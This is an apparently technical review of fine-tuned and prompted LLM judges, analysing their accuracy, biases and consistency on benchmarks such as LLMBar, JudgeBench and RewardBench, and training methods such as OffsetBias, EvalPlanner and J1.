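A classifier maps an input to one of a few labels and can do nothing else. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task with one prompt template reduced the judges to this, and that they had overfitted to their training data. To test the idea, they trained three new models on each of the four judges' datasets:

- a Vicuna model that writes out its evaluation as text, as the original judges do
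- a Vicuna model whose text output they replaced with a single new layer that gives only the label or score
- DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, about a twentieth of Vicuna's size

The three models scored about the same on JudgeLM's test (82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%) and on PandaLM's (72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3%). The first model should have scored much higher than the others if judging drew on Vicuna's wider abilities. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, with 31.7% against 47.6%, possibly because its input is limited to 512 tokens and many of the test items are longer.

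So a small classifier could do as well as a fine-tuned language model on these tests. A judge can evidently score above 80% on JudgeLM's test without doing anything that needs a 7-billion-parameter model, so a high score there is weak evidence that the judge can reason about an answer.

One result in *PandaLM* seems to contradict this. A version trained on verdicts alone scored 47.3%, compared with 59.3% for the version that also learned to write reasons and reference answers, but the verdict-only version probably failed to train properly. A judge that always chose the second response would get the same 47.3%, because that response is the better one in 472 of the 999 test pairs. Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit from explanations. Training JudgeLM to explain before scoring left its agreement with GPT-4 at 75.5%, against 75.9% for scoring first.

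In the second part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues compared the verdicts themselves, measuring agreement with the F1 score, which is 100 when two sets of verdicts are identical. On JudgeLM's test, the three new models had F1 scores of 83 to 85 with each other, but only about 65 with GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

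The three models agreed with each other more than with the test's labels (F1 scores of 68 to 72), so they must have made many of the same mistakes. All three may have learned the same shortcuts, such as preferring the longer answer. But noisy labels would produce the same pattern without any shortcuts. If GPT-4 labels a certain kind of pair one way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, roughly at random, a model that learns this well will always predict the more common label. Two such models would agree with each other on every pair of that kind, but with the labels on only 80%. GPT-4's labels are somewhat noisy, since a later version disagreed with 16% of them.

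DeBERTa's result on LLMBar also counts against the classifier explanation. It averaged about 40% on the adversarial subsets, 9 points above the best of the four judges. If being a classifier caused the failure, DeBERTa, the only model designed as a classifier, should not have done best. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to generate fluent text come to prefer it, and that DeBERTa avoids this because it doesn't generate text. That is possible, but they don't make clear what they trained this DeBERTa on. One sentence could mean that they trained it on LLMBar itself, which would make the comparison worthless.

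Zhu and colleagues found better evidence of narrow training in a problem they called format bias. When they gave correct reference answers at test time to a version of JudgeLM trained without them, its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, and the share of verdicts biased towards the first response rose from 19.8% to 29.4%. A version trained with references reached 80.2% agreement. Training on examples both with and without references fixed most of the problem, so this narrowness came from the training data and was fairly easy to avoid.

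### Did the judges stop following instructions?

Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's mean accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 82.8% by adding three things to the prompt. The first was a list of general rules, such as giving more weight to whether a response follows the instruction than to its tone or level of detail. The second told GPT-4 to write up to three questions that a good answer to the specific instruction should satisfy, and the third told it to write its own answer for reference. Most of the gain came from the rules, which raised accuracy to 80.8% on their own.

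GPT-4 scored 76.6% when given the rules and asked to explain its reasoning before its verdict, about 4 points lower than with the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations were often even more biased towards the better-looking response.

None of the prompt changes that Huang and colleagues tried improved the fine-tuned judges. When told to explain before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first, as in their usual output format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt left PandaLM's accuracy almost unchanged on both tests but lowered JudgeLM's from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's test. The failure to explain first is good evidence that these two judges had lost some ability to follow instructions, assuming their base models had it.

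The worked examples are weaker evidence because they also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9% on PandaLM's test. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that both techniques improved the proprietary models by a large margin. Zeng and colleagues found that one or two examples made no real difference to GPT-4 on LLMBar.

The contrast with GPT-4's improvement is also not fully direct. Zeng and colleagues tested their prompts on adversarial pairs, and their best prompts tell the judge what to attend to. Huang and colleagues tested only explanations and worked examples, and only on ordinary pairs. Their experiments therefore don't show whether JudgeLM would do better on LLMBar if its prompt told it to prioritize the instruction.

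Fine-tuned judges can be more accurate when they are given a reference answer. When Zeng and colleagues gave Prometheus-13B one written by GPT-4, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 47.7% to 59.7%. However, GPT-4 did part of the judge's work by solving the task first.

### How well did the base models do without judge training?

Testing each base model on LLMBar before and after judge training would show what fine-tuning changed, but Huang and colleagues left the base models out of their LLMBar comparison. GPT-4 is a poor substitute for them because it differs from JudgeLM in size, training data and almost everything else.

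A first hint is that Llama 2 70B Chat, a prompted model with no judge training, also did badly on the adversarial pairs in Zeng and colleagues' tests. It scored 77.0% on the natural pairs and 32.6% on the adversarial ones. ChatGPT and JudgeLM had about the same adversarial score, although Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as JudgeLM. Better prompts raised Llama 2's adversarial score only to 43.4%. Google's PaLM 2 scored 60.7% before any improvement to the prompt, so GPT-4 wasn't the only prompted judge of the time to score above chance.

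Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, come closer to providing the missing control. They tested several untuned Llama chat models on the adversarial pairs, including a Llama 2 model. Their results table lists this model at 13 billion parameters, which would match the size and type of Auto-J's base model, but their text says 7 billion. They report accuracy over all 319 pairs, so the other scores must be converted from subset means for comparison.

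| Judge | Accuracy on all 319 adversarial pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, untuned | 32.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 25.4% |

Auto-J is 46 points behind GPT-4, and a related untuned model is 39 points behind. On these figures, judge training accounts for at most 7 points of the gap. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that 7-point difference runs from just below zero to about 14 points. Jeong and colleagues also included Zeng and colleagues' rules in the prompt, which may have helped the untuned model, and Auto-J may have lost points for calling ties.

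Fine-tuning probably didn't destroy much ability to judge adversarial pairs, because Llama 2 had little of it to begin with. Training brought Auto-J within a few points of GPT-4 on ordinary pairs, but the improvement didn't extend to adversarial ones. This may be because the training data contained ordinary pairs, in which the better answer usually looks better too. A model can learn to predict those labels without learning to check whether an answer does what the instruction asked.

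The control is harder to run for the other two base models. Untuned Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's test. The PandaLM researchers had similar trouble getting untuned LLaMA to keep to a format, so they compared the probabilities the model assigned to continuations such as "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better". The same method would work on LLMBar. For these models, judge training clearly added the basic ability to return a usable verdict.

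Newer base models score higher even before any training as judges. Jeong and colleagues report 41.4% for the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Llama 3.1 of the same size, they report 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another. Even the lower figure is 17 points above that of Llama 2 13B.

### Did the ChatGPT filter make the judges look worse?

LLMBar's filter kept pairs that misled ChatGPT. Of the four judges, PandaLM should be the most affected by this filter, because it learned from the verdicts of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time. PandaLM did have the lowest mean accuracy on adversarial pairs among the three pairwise judges, at 26.7%. But JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4, scored only 4 points higher, and the two judges' different base models could also explain that gap.

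Two other results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that the filter isn't the main cause. They tested two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project on the adversarial pairs. The one trained on labels from language models scored only 31.1%, and the one trained on labels from people scored only 38.0%. Human labels seem to have helped a little, but a model can evidently learn to prefer the wrong response without imitating ChatGPT.

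They also built a small extra set, apparently without the filter. They took a weak answer and a strong answer to the same question, and searched for a constraint on the wording that only the weak answer met. Adding this constraint to the question as its first priority made the weak answer the right choice. With the general rules in the prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat chose it only 21.3% of the time, PaLM 2 19.1% and GPT-4 46.6%. A judge that couldn't check the constraint and had no other preference would score about 50%, so the lower scores mean that the judges were drawn to the better-written answer, though some errors may also come from difficulty in checking the constraint.

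The filter probably does widen the gap between GPT-4 and the small judges, and none of these results shows by how much.

### Does comparing two responses make the problem worse?

Jeong and colleagues propose that the pairwise format partly caused the failures. When a judge compares two responses side by side, differences in style stand out, and it may give less weight to whether each response follows the instruction. They compared pairwise judging with separate scoring on the adversarial pairs, using the same models for both.

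| Judge | Pairwise | Scored separately | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | +16.3 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 39.2% | 48.9% | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | +1.9 |

Prometheus 2, a later fine-tuned judge, can score responses separately or compare them in pairs. The advantage of separate scoring is small for the strongest models. Zeng and colleagues found almost none for GPT-4, which was 74.0% accurate when it scored responses separately and 73.1% accurate when it compared them in pairs.

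Part of the weaker judges' improvement may be illusory. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Prometheus 2 rose from well below 50% to about 50%, which is what random scores would give. Scoring each response separately stopped them from favouring the wrong one but didn't enable them to find the right one. Llama 3.1 is a better example of real improvement because it ended up clearly above chance.

On ordinary pairs, pairwise comparison improves accuracy instead. On RewardBench's chat pairs, GPT-4 scored 95.8% in pairwise comparison and 88.6% when it scored each response separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88.0% and 75.7%. Ordinary responses usually differ in real quality, and seeing both helps a judge notice the difference.

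To find out why pairwise judges go wrong, Jeong and colleagues also had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response it went on to choose, but gave it too little weight next to that response's more attractive qualities.

Their remedy, called PrePair, has the judge assess each response separately in writing, then read both assessments and choose. In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One response lists applications in medicine, finance and transport, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list for its breadth when it was given both responses together. When it assessed the list alone, it wrote that the user had asked for a single example, and it then chose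 the vacuum cleaner.

PrePair raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.6% to 70.8% without any training. It raised Prometheus 2's from 39.2% to 48.6%, which is still no better than guessing.

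## Can a small judge tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one?

By early 2025, the best small judges could tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one about as well as GPT-4o, but neither did it well. On JudgeBench's 350 correctness pairs, a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

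### The original JudgeBench scores

The table shows some of the consistent accuracies (in per cent) that Tan and colleagues measured, with the number of pairs per subject in the header. The prompted judges were all instructed to give their own answer before the verdict.

| Judge | Type | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |
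| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 23.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 38.3 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 34.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 40.3 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 28.6 | 36.6 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 41.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 40.3 |
| Skywork Critic 8B | Fine-tuned | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | Fine-tuned | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
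| GRM-Gemma 2B | Reward model | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |
| Skywork Reward 8B | Reward model | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Skywork Reward 27B | Reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
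| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The accuracy gap between the small judges and o3-mini depends heavily on the subject. A reward model with 2 billion parameters came within 5 points of o3-mini on knowledge questions, but trailed it by 37 points on reasoning and 45 on coding. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but less than 5 on knowledge, because more reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

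Coding was the worst subject for small judges. Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, and the smaller Skywork critic got 14. (With so few pairs, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 65%.)

Having models debate the pair didn't improve accuracy. In ChatEval, two GPT-4o agents debate for up to four turns and then score both responses. It got 34.0%, far below GPT-4o alone.

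### Were the early judges worse than guessing?

Tan and colleagues write that every fine-tuned judge except Skywork's scored significantly below the 50% they give for random guessing. That baseline is right only for a judge that picks the same response when the order of the two responses is swapped. The appendix to their paper describes several operational failures that pushed these judges well below 50%.

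PandaLM and JudgeLM could process only 2,048 tokens, and a question with two responses often exceeded that limit. Tan and colleagues cut the beginnings of the responses, because the final answers come at the end and cutting the ends had worked worse. The judges therefore received each response's conclusion, but sometimes not all the reasoning that led to it.

PandaLM also called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and another 62 were unreadable. The other 159 picked a winner. Even if all 159 had been right and each had been for a different pair, PandaLM would have scored only 45%. One version of Prometheus 2 gave 246 unreadable verdicts, such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B".

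The most common problem was inconsistency. JudgeLM-7B changed its verdict on 59.7% of pairs when the responses were swapped. A judge that guessed on the remaining pairs would get about half of them right, and the last column of the table below lists this estimated score for each judge.

| Judge | Ties (of 700) | Unreadable (of 700) | Pairs judged inconsistently | Score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
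| JudgeLM-7B | 72 | 0 | 59.7% | 25.1% | 20–30% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 33 | 0 | 54.6% | 26.9% | 23–27% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 92 | 0 | 38.0% | 35.7% | 31–44% |
| Auto-J-13B | 33 | 0 | 43.7% | 36.6% | 28–33% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0 | 73 | 52.3% | 34.9% | 24–34% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0 | 41 | 40.0% | 40.3% | 30–36% |
| Skywork Critic 8B | 0 | 0 | 18.9% | 53.4% | 41% |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 0 | 0 | 18.3% | 57.4% | 41% |

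The estimates are ranges because JudgeBench gives credit for a right verdict paired with a tie, and the published inconsistency rates may include such pairs. The low end assumes every inconsistent pair was a full contradiction, while the high end assumes as many as possible involved a tie or an unreadable verdict and that the judge had an even chance of credit for those.

No judge in the table scores below the range expected from guessing, so the claim that the early judges were worse than chance doesn't hold up. The JudgeLM models did about as well as guessing, and Auto-J and the larger Prometheus 2 did slightly better. On LLMBar, by contrast, polished wrong responses do seem to have misled some of the same judges. JudgeBench's paired responses look alike, which gives a judge little reason to prefer the wrong one.

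The same correction applies to GPT-4o, which Tan and colleagues describe as only slightly better than random guessing. They report inconsistency rates only for fine-tuned judges, but if GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts on, say, 20% of pairs, the guessing baseline would be 40% rather than 50%.

### What judge training added

The two Skywork critics started from Llama 3.1 models, which Tan and colleagues also tested as prompted judges. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 52.3% to 57.4%. Assuming the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the smaller model's gain is about 5 to 20 points. The larger model's gain could be due to chance.

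The smaller model gained 29 points in maths, 13 in knowledge, 8 in reasoning and none in coding. The critic achieved this while writing only its verdict, whereas the base model first wrote its own answer and an analysis of both responses. However, some of the gain may come from better consistency. The base model could also call ties, which the critic never did.

That caution matters more for Prometheus 2 7B, which scored 34.9% against 7.4% for its base model, a Mistral model of the same size. The Mistral model chose the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts with one prompt and called a tie in 618 with another. Training clearly taught Prometheus to give usable verdicts, but the jump from 7% to 35% is weak evidence that it got better at finding errors.

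Consistency also explains why Skywork's 8B reward model seems so much better than its 8B critic (62.3% against 53.4%). The critic gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of pairs, and half of those verdicts were right, so its average accuracy was 62.9%. The reward model cannot give contradictory verdicts, so its average accuracy stays at 62.3%, about the same as the critic's.

### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

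Tan and colleagues also had four large models answer the JudgeBench questions. Each cell shows the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
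| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(The paper swaps Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths. A score of 63.27%, as printed for maths, is impossible on 56 questions.)

The overall figures are strikingly close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But four models are a small sample, and similar totals don't show that a model judges correctly on the same questions it can solve. If $s$ is the share of problems a model can solve, $f$ the share of those it nevertheless misjudges, and $g$ its success rate on pairs from problems it can't solve, then

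$$\text{judging score} = s(1-f) + (1-s)\,g$$

With $s = 55\%$, a judge with $f = 0$ and $g = 0$ scores 55%. This would happen if it always picked the response that matched its own answer, and its wrong answers always matched the wrong response. A judge with $f = 25\%$ and $g = 35\%$ scores almost the same, 57%, even though it picks the wrong response on a quarter of the problems it can solve.

In maths, all four models were better at judging responses than at solving the problems themselves. This makes sense if a model's own wrong answer often matches neither response, since the model can still look for a mistake in one of them.

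On coding, the result was reversed for all four, possibly because a coding problem has many correct solutions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a bigger dartboard, which is easier to hit but can still have an edge that is hard to trace exactly. A solver needs only one program that works, whereas a judge has to decide whether someone else's program fails on some unusual input. Writing its own program for comparison doesn't help the judge much, because two correct programs can look completely different.

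### Models that solve the problem and still misjudge it

Question-by-question tests show that $f$ is well above zero. In *S2J*, several popular judges misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of response pairs for problems they could solve. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.3% over three subjects, compared with 50% for random guessing, so knowing how to solve a problem gave this small judge only a modest advantage.

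In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$ and the sum is 10. Qwen solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it praised a response that arrived at (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticised the correct response because (8, 2) supposedly didn't follow from the steps.

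*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) found something similar on finance, maths and reasoning questions. It measured each judge's agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each judge compared a correct response to an incorrect one, using no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a correct answer written by a person.

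| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference answer, Qwen, the small judge, was no better at judging responses to questions it could answer than to ones it couldn't. When it was given its own answer as a reference, it did much better on the questions it could answer, so it had useful knowledge that it didn't apply unprompted.

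This also helps reconcile the findings of Tan and colleagues with *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which describes the link between solving and judging as weak. Lin and colleagues had 11 models decide whether single responses were correct. As on JudgeBench, models that solved more questions were generally better judges. But the question-level correlation between solving and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. They controlled for whether the response was correct, because most judges accept responses too readily and so do well on correct ones whether or not they can solve the question.

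The correlations were probably weak partly for a statistical reason. When a model solves nearly every question, as several did on one of the maths sets, there is little variation to correlate. But the correlations were also low on MMLU-Pro, where the models made many mistakes. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, using their own answers improved judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. A weaker model's answer is too often wrong, which leads the model to reject correct responses that disagree with that answer.

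Written reasoning can also help a judge apply what it learned in training. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models as prompted judges with their thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's maths and coding pairs rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, using about two and a half times the computation. Those pairs are much easier than JudgeBench's, so the result doesn't show that the model can judge hard problems. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 51.5% to 70.3% on the same pairs but stayed below 50% on the hard chat pairs in both modes.

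### How much of the difficulty is knowing the answer?

Supplying the correct answer removes most of the difference between strong and weak judges. In the *S2J* experiments, judges of very different ability all reached about 95% when the prompt included the correct answer. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human answer as a reference agreed with the graders more closely than GPT-4o did with its own answer (0.63 against 0.52). GPT-4o was ahead when the judges compared two responses (0.64 against 0.56), so the result is less general than Krumdick and colleagues present it.

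The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. In their tests, judges given a deliberately wrong reference were less accurate than judges given none.

*SLMJury* tested how well small models could judge solutions, one at a time, with an answer key. The sixteen models had at most 14 billion parameters, and none was trained for judging. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters reached 88.2%. These scores somewhat overstate the judges' ability, because many of the solutions were correct. One of the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% of the problems in one of the maths sets, so a judge that accepted all of its solutions there would score 95% on them.

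Model size matters again when the judge has no answer key. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly whether an answer was correct and found a significant gap between small and large models. Groups of small judges that deliberated narrowed the gap, and on one maths set they matched or beat larger models. But debate reduced accuracy in every setup that *SLMJury* tested, so the benefit seems to depend on how the judges deliberate or on whether they already have the answer.

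### Can a model judge what it cannot solve?

Tan and colleagues cite Skywork's 8B reward model as evidence that training can turn a weak model into a judge of stronger ones. It scored 62.3%, while its base model scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. Inconsistency again explains some of the gap. If the base model contradicted itself on 43% of pairs, its average accuracy would also be 62.3%.

The reward model could also have reached its score without correctly judging problems it can't solve, except by chance. A judge that recognised the right response on a quarter of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score 62.5% on average. An 8-billion-parameter model might well be able to solve a quarter of these problems.

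There are better reasons to think that a model can judge solutions to problems it can't solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that this is possible for a type of reward model that scores a response by how much training has raised its probability. Such a model can rank a correct response first by raising its probability from, say, one in a billion to two in a billion, and still almost never write that response itself. The paper's experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. They are hard to find but easy to check, and reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter model learned to check them with at least 98% accuracy on new cases.

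Most of JudgeBench's questions can't be checked so easily. To verify the capacity of a noisy channel, a judge more or less has to work it out. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so the solver and the judge both only have to recognise the answer. This removes an advantage the judge might otherwise have, since people often recognise a name they can't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models.

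In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult maths, three models checked their own solutions step by step. Their verdicts were correct more often than the steps were. This shows only that the models did better than a judge that accepts every step, which would be right 70% of the time if 70% of the steps were correct.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 65.6% of a standard set of maths problems, 6 percentage points more than the version trained on solving. If learning to judge solutions makes a model better at solving problems, the two skills probably draw on much of the same knowledge.

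### Hard problems and well-made mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the link between solving and judging ability changes with difficulty. Fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solved problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, then accepted or rejected one another's solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, better solvers were steadily better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, the link mostly disappeared. In maths, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, however good the judge was at solving.

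Many of JudgeBench's questions are probably moderately difficult for models near GPT-4o's level, which may be why solving and judging seemed so closely linked there.

Wrong solutions are also harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model tends to make one early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the rest of the solution is consistent. This fits the JudgeBench results, where all five judges did worse on pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on those written by GPT-4o.

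Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter a model's maths solutions, keeping only those the judge accepted. Qwen2.5-7B filtered almost as well as GPT-4o when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the solutions, but neither judge helped much in these cases. Filtering raised the share of correct solutions by about 10 percentage points at most, and GPT-4o's advantage was clearest on problems of medium difficulty.

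## Which training methods make a small judge more accurate?

Training can remove most of a small judge's tendency to prefer attractive wrong answers. Several methods have raised models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from around 50% to between 74% and 84% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, which include LLMBar's adversarial ones. Training has helped small judges less in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Average accuracy on these pairs rose by about 2 to 5 percentage points where the gain can be calculated. Gains in consistent accuracy are larger, partly because trained judges give contradictory verdicts less often.

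### Pairs that counter surface bias

One possible remedy for the early judges' weakness is to add training pairs in which the worse response looks better. *OffsetBias* (2024) introduced training pairs to counter six known biases, such as a preference for longer or more concrete responses. Its test, EvalBiasBench, has 160 comparisons covering the same six biases.

Llama 3 8B scored 51.2% on this test before judge training, 66.3% after training on ordinary preference data, and 85.0% with the OffsetBias pairs added. The ordinary data helped with some biases and made others worse. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.5% on the length comparisons, but fell from 61.5% to 34.6% on questions that refer to material they don't include. Adding the OffsetBias pairs raised the latter to 92.3%. (Each bias has only 24 to 34 comparisons, so these figures are rough.)

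The training pairs and the test target the same biases, so the 85.0% score probably overstates how well the judge would do on other misleading pairs. RewardBench is a more independent check. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the OffsetBias judge at 80.3% on its hard chat pairs and untrained Llama 3 8B at 44.7%.

### Self-taught judges

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), from Meta, introduced a way to train a judge without human labels. A language model writes a slightly altered version of an instruction and answers the altered version. That answer, however well written, should be a worse response to the original instruction than a direct answer. LLMBar's adversarial GPTInst pairs are built in almost the same way, so this method trains the judge on similar pairs.

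The model being trained judges pairs of responses for which the correct verdict is known. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the evaluations that reach that verdict, and the improved judge produces the evaluations for the next round. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, this raised Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%, but repeated rounds could amplify the model's initial biases.

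EvalPlanner (2025), also from Meta, added pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. Its judge writes a plan for the evaluation, carries it out and then gives a verdict. Training alternates SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

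Here $y^+$ is an evaluation with the right verdict and $y^-$ is one with the wrong verdict. $\pi$ is the probability the judge gives each evaluation, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the judge before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the judge and the reference model. The loss falls as the judge raises the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, compared with the reference model.

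### Reinforcement learning on known verdicts

*J1* used EvalPlanner's 22,000 training pairs but replaced SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning (RL). About 17,000 of the pairs start from real user prompts, with the worse response made by the altered-instruction method. The other 5,000 are correctness pairs from the MATH dataset. The correct verdict is known for every pair, so a simple rule can reward the judge for reaching it.

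The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). For each pair, the judge writes five evaluations, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the five verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The two right evaluations get $A = +1.22$ and the three wrong ones get $A = -0.82$. Training makes evaluations with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If all five verdicts are right, or all five are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

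Each response pair appears in both orders within the same training batch to reduce positional bias. The table gives scores in per cent for the resulting judges, their base models and EvalPlanner.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
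| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| JudgeBench (consistent accuracy) | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner's training made the judge much better on RewardBench and RM-Bench but no better on correctness pairs. With the same data, RL improved all four scores. The larger model gained on correctness pairs from both methods, perhaps because it could already solve more of the problems. (The RewardBench scores may slightly flatter J1, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to keep.)

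PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, enough to break down the smaller judge's gain by subject. The judge gained 9.3 points on MMLU-Pro's general knowledge questions and 7.1 on maths, but only 1.8 on graduate-level science and 3.0 on code. The maths questions come from the same dataset as some of the training problems.

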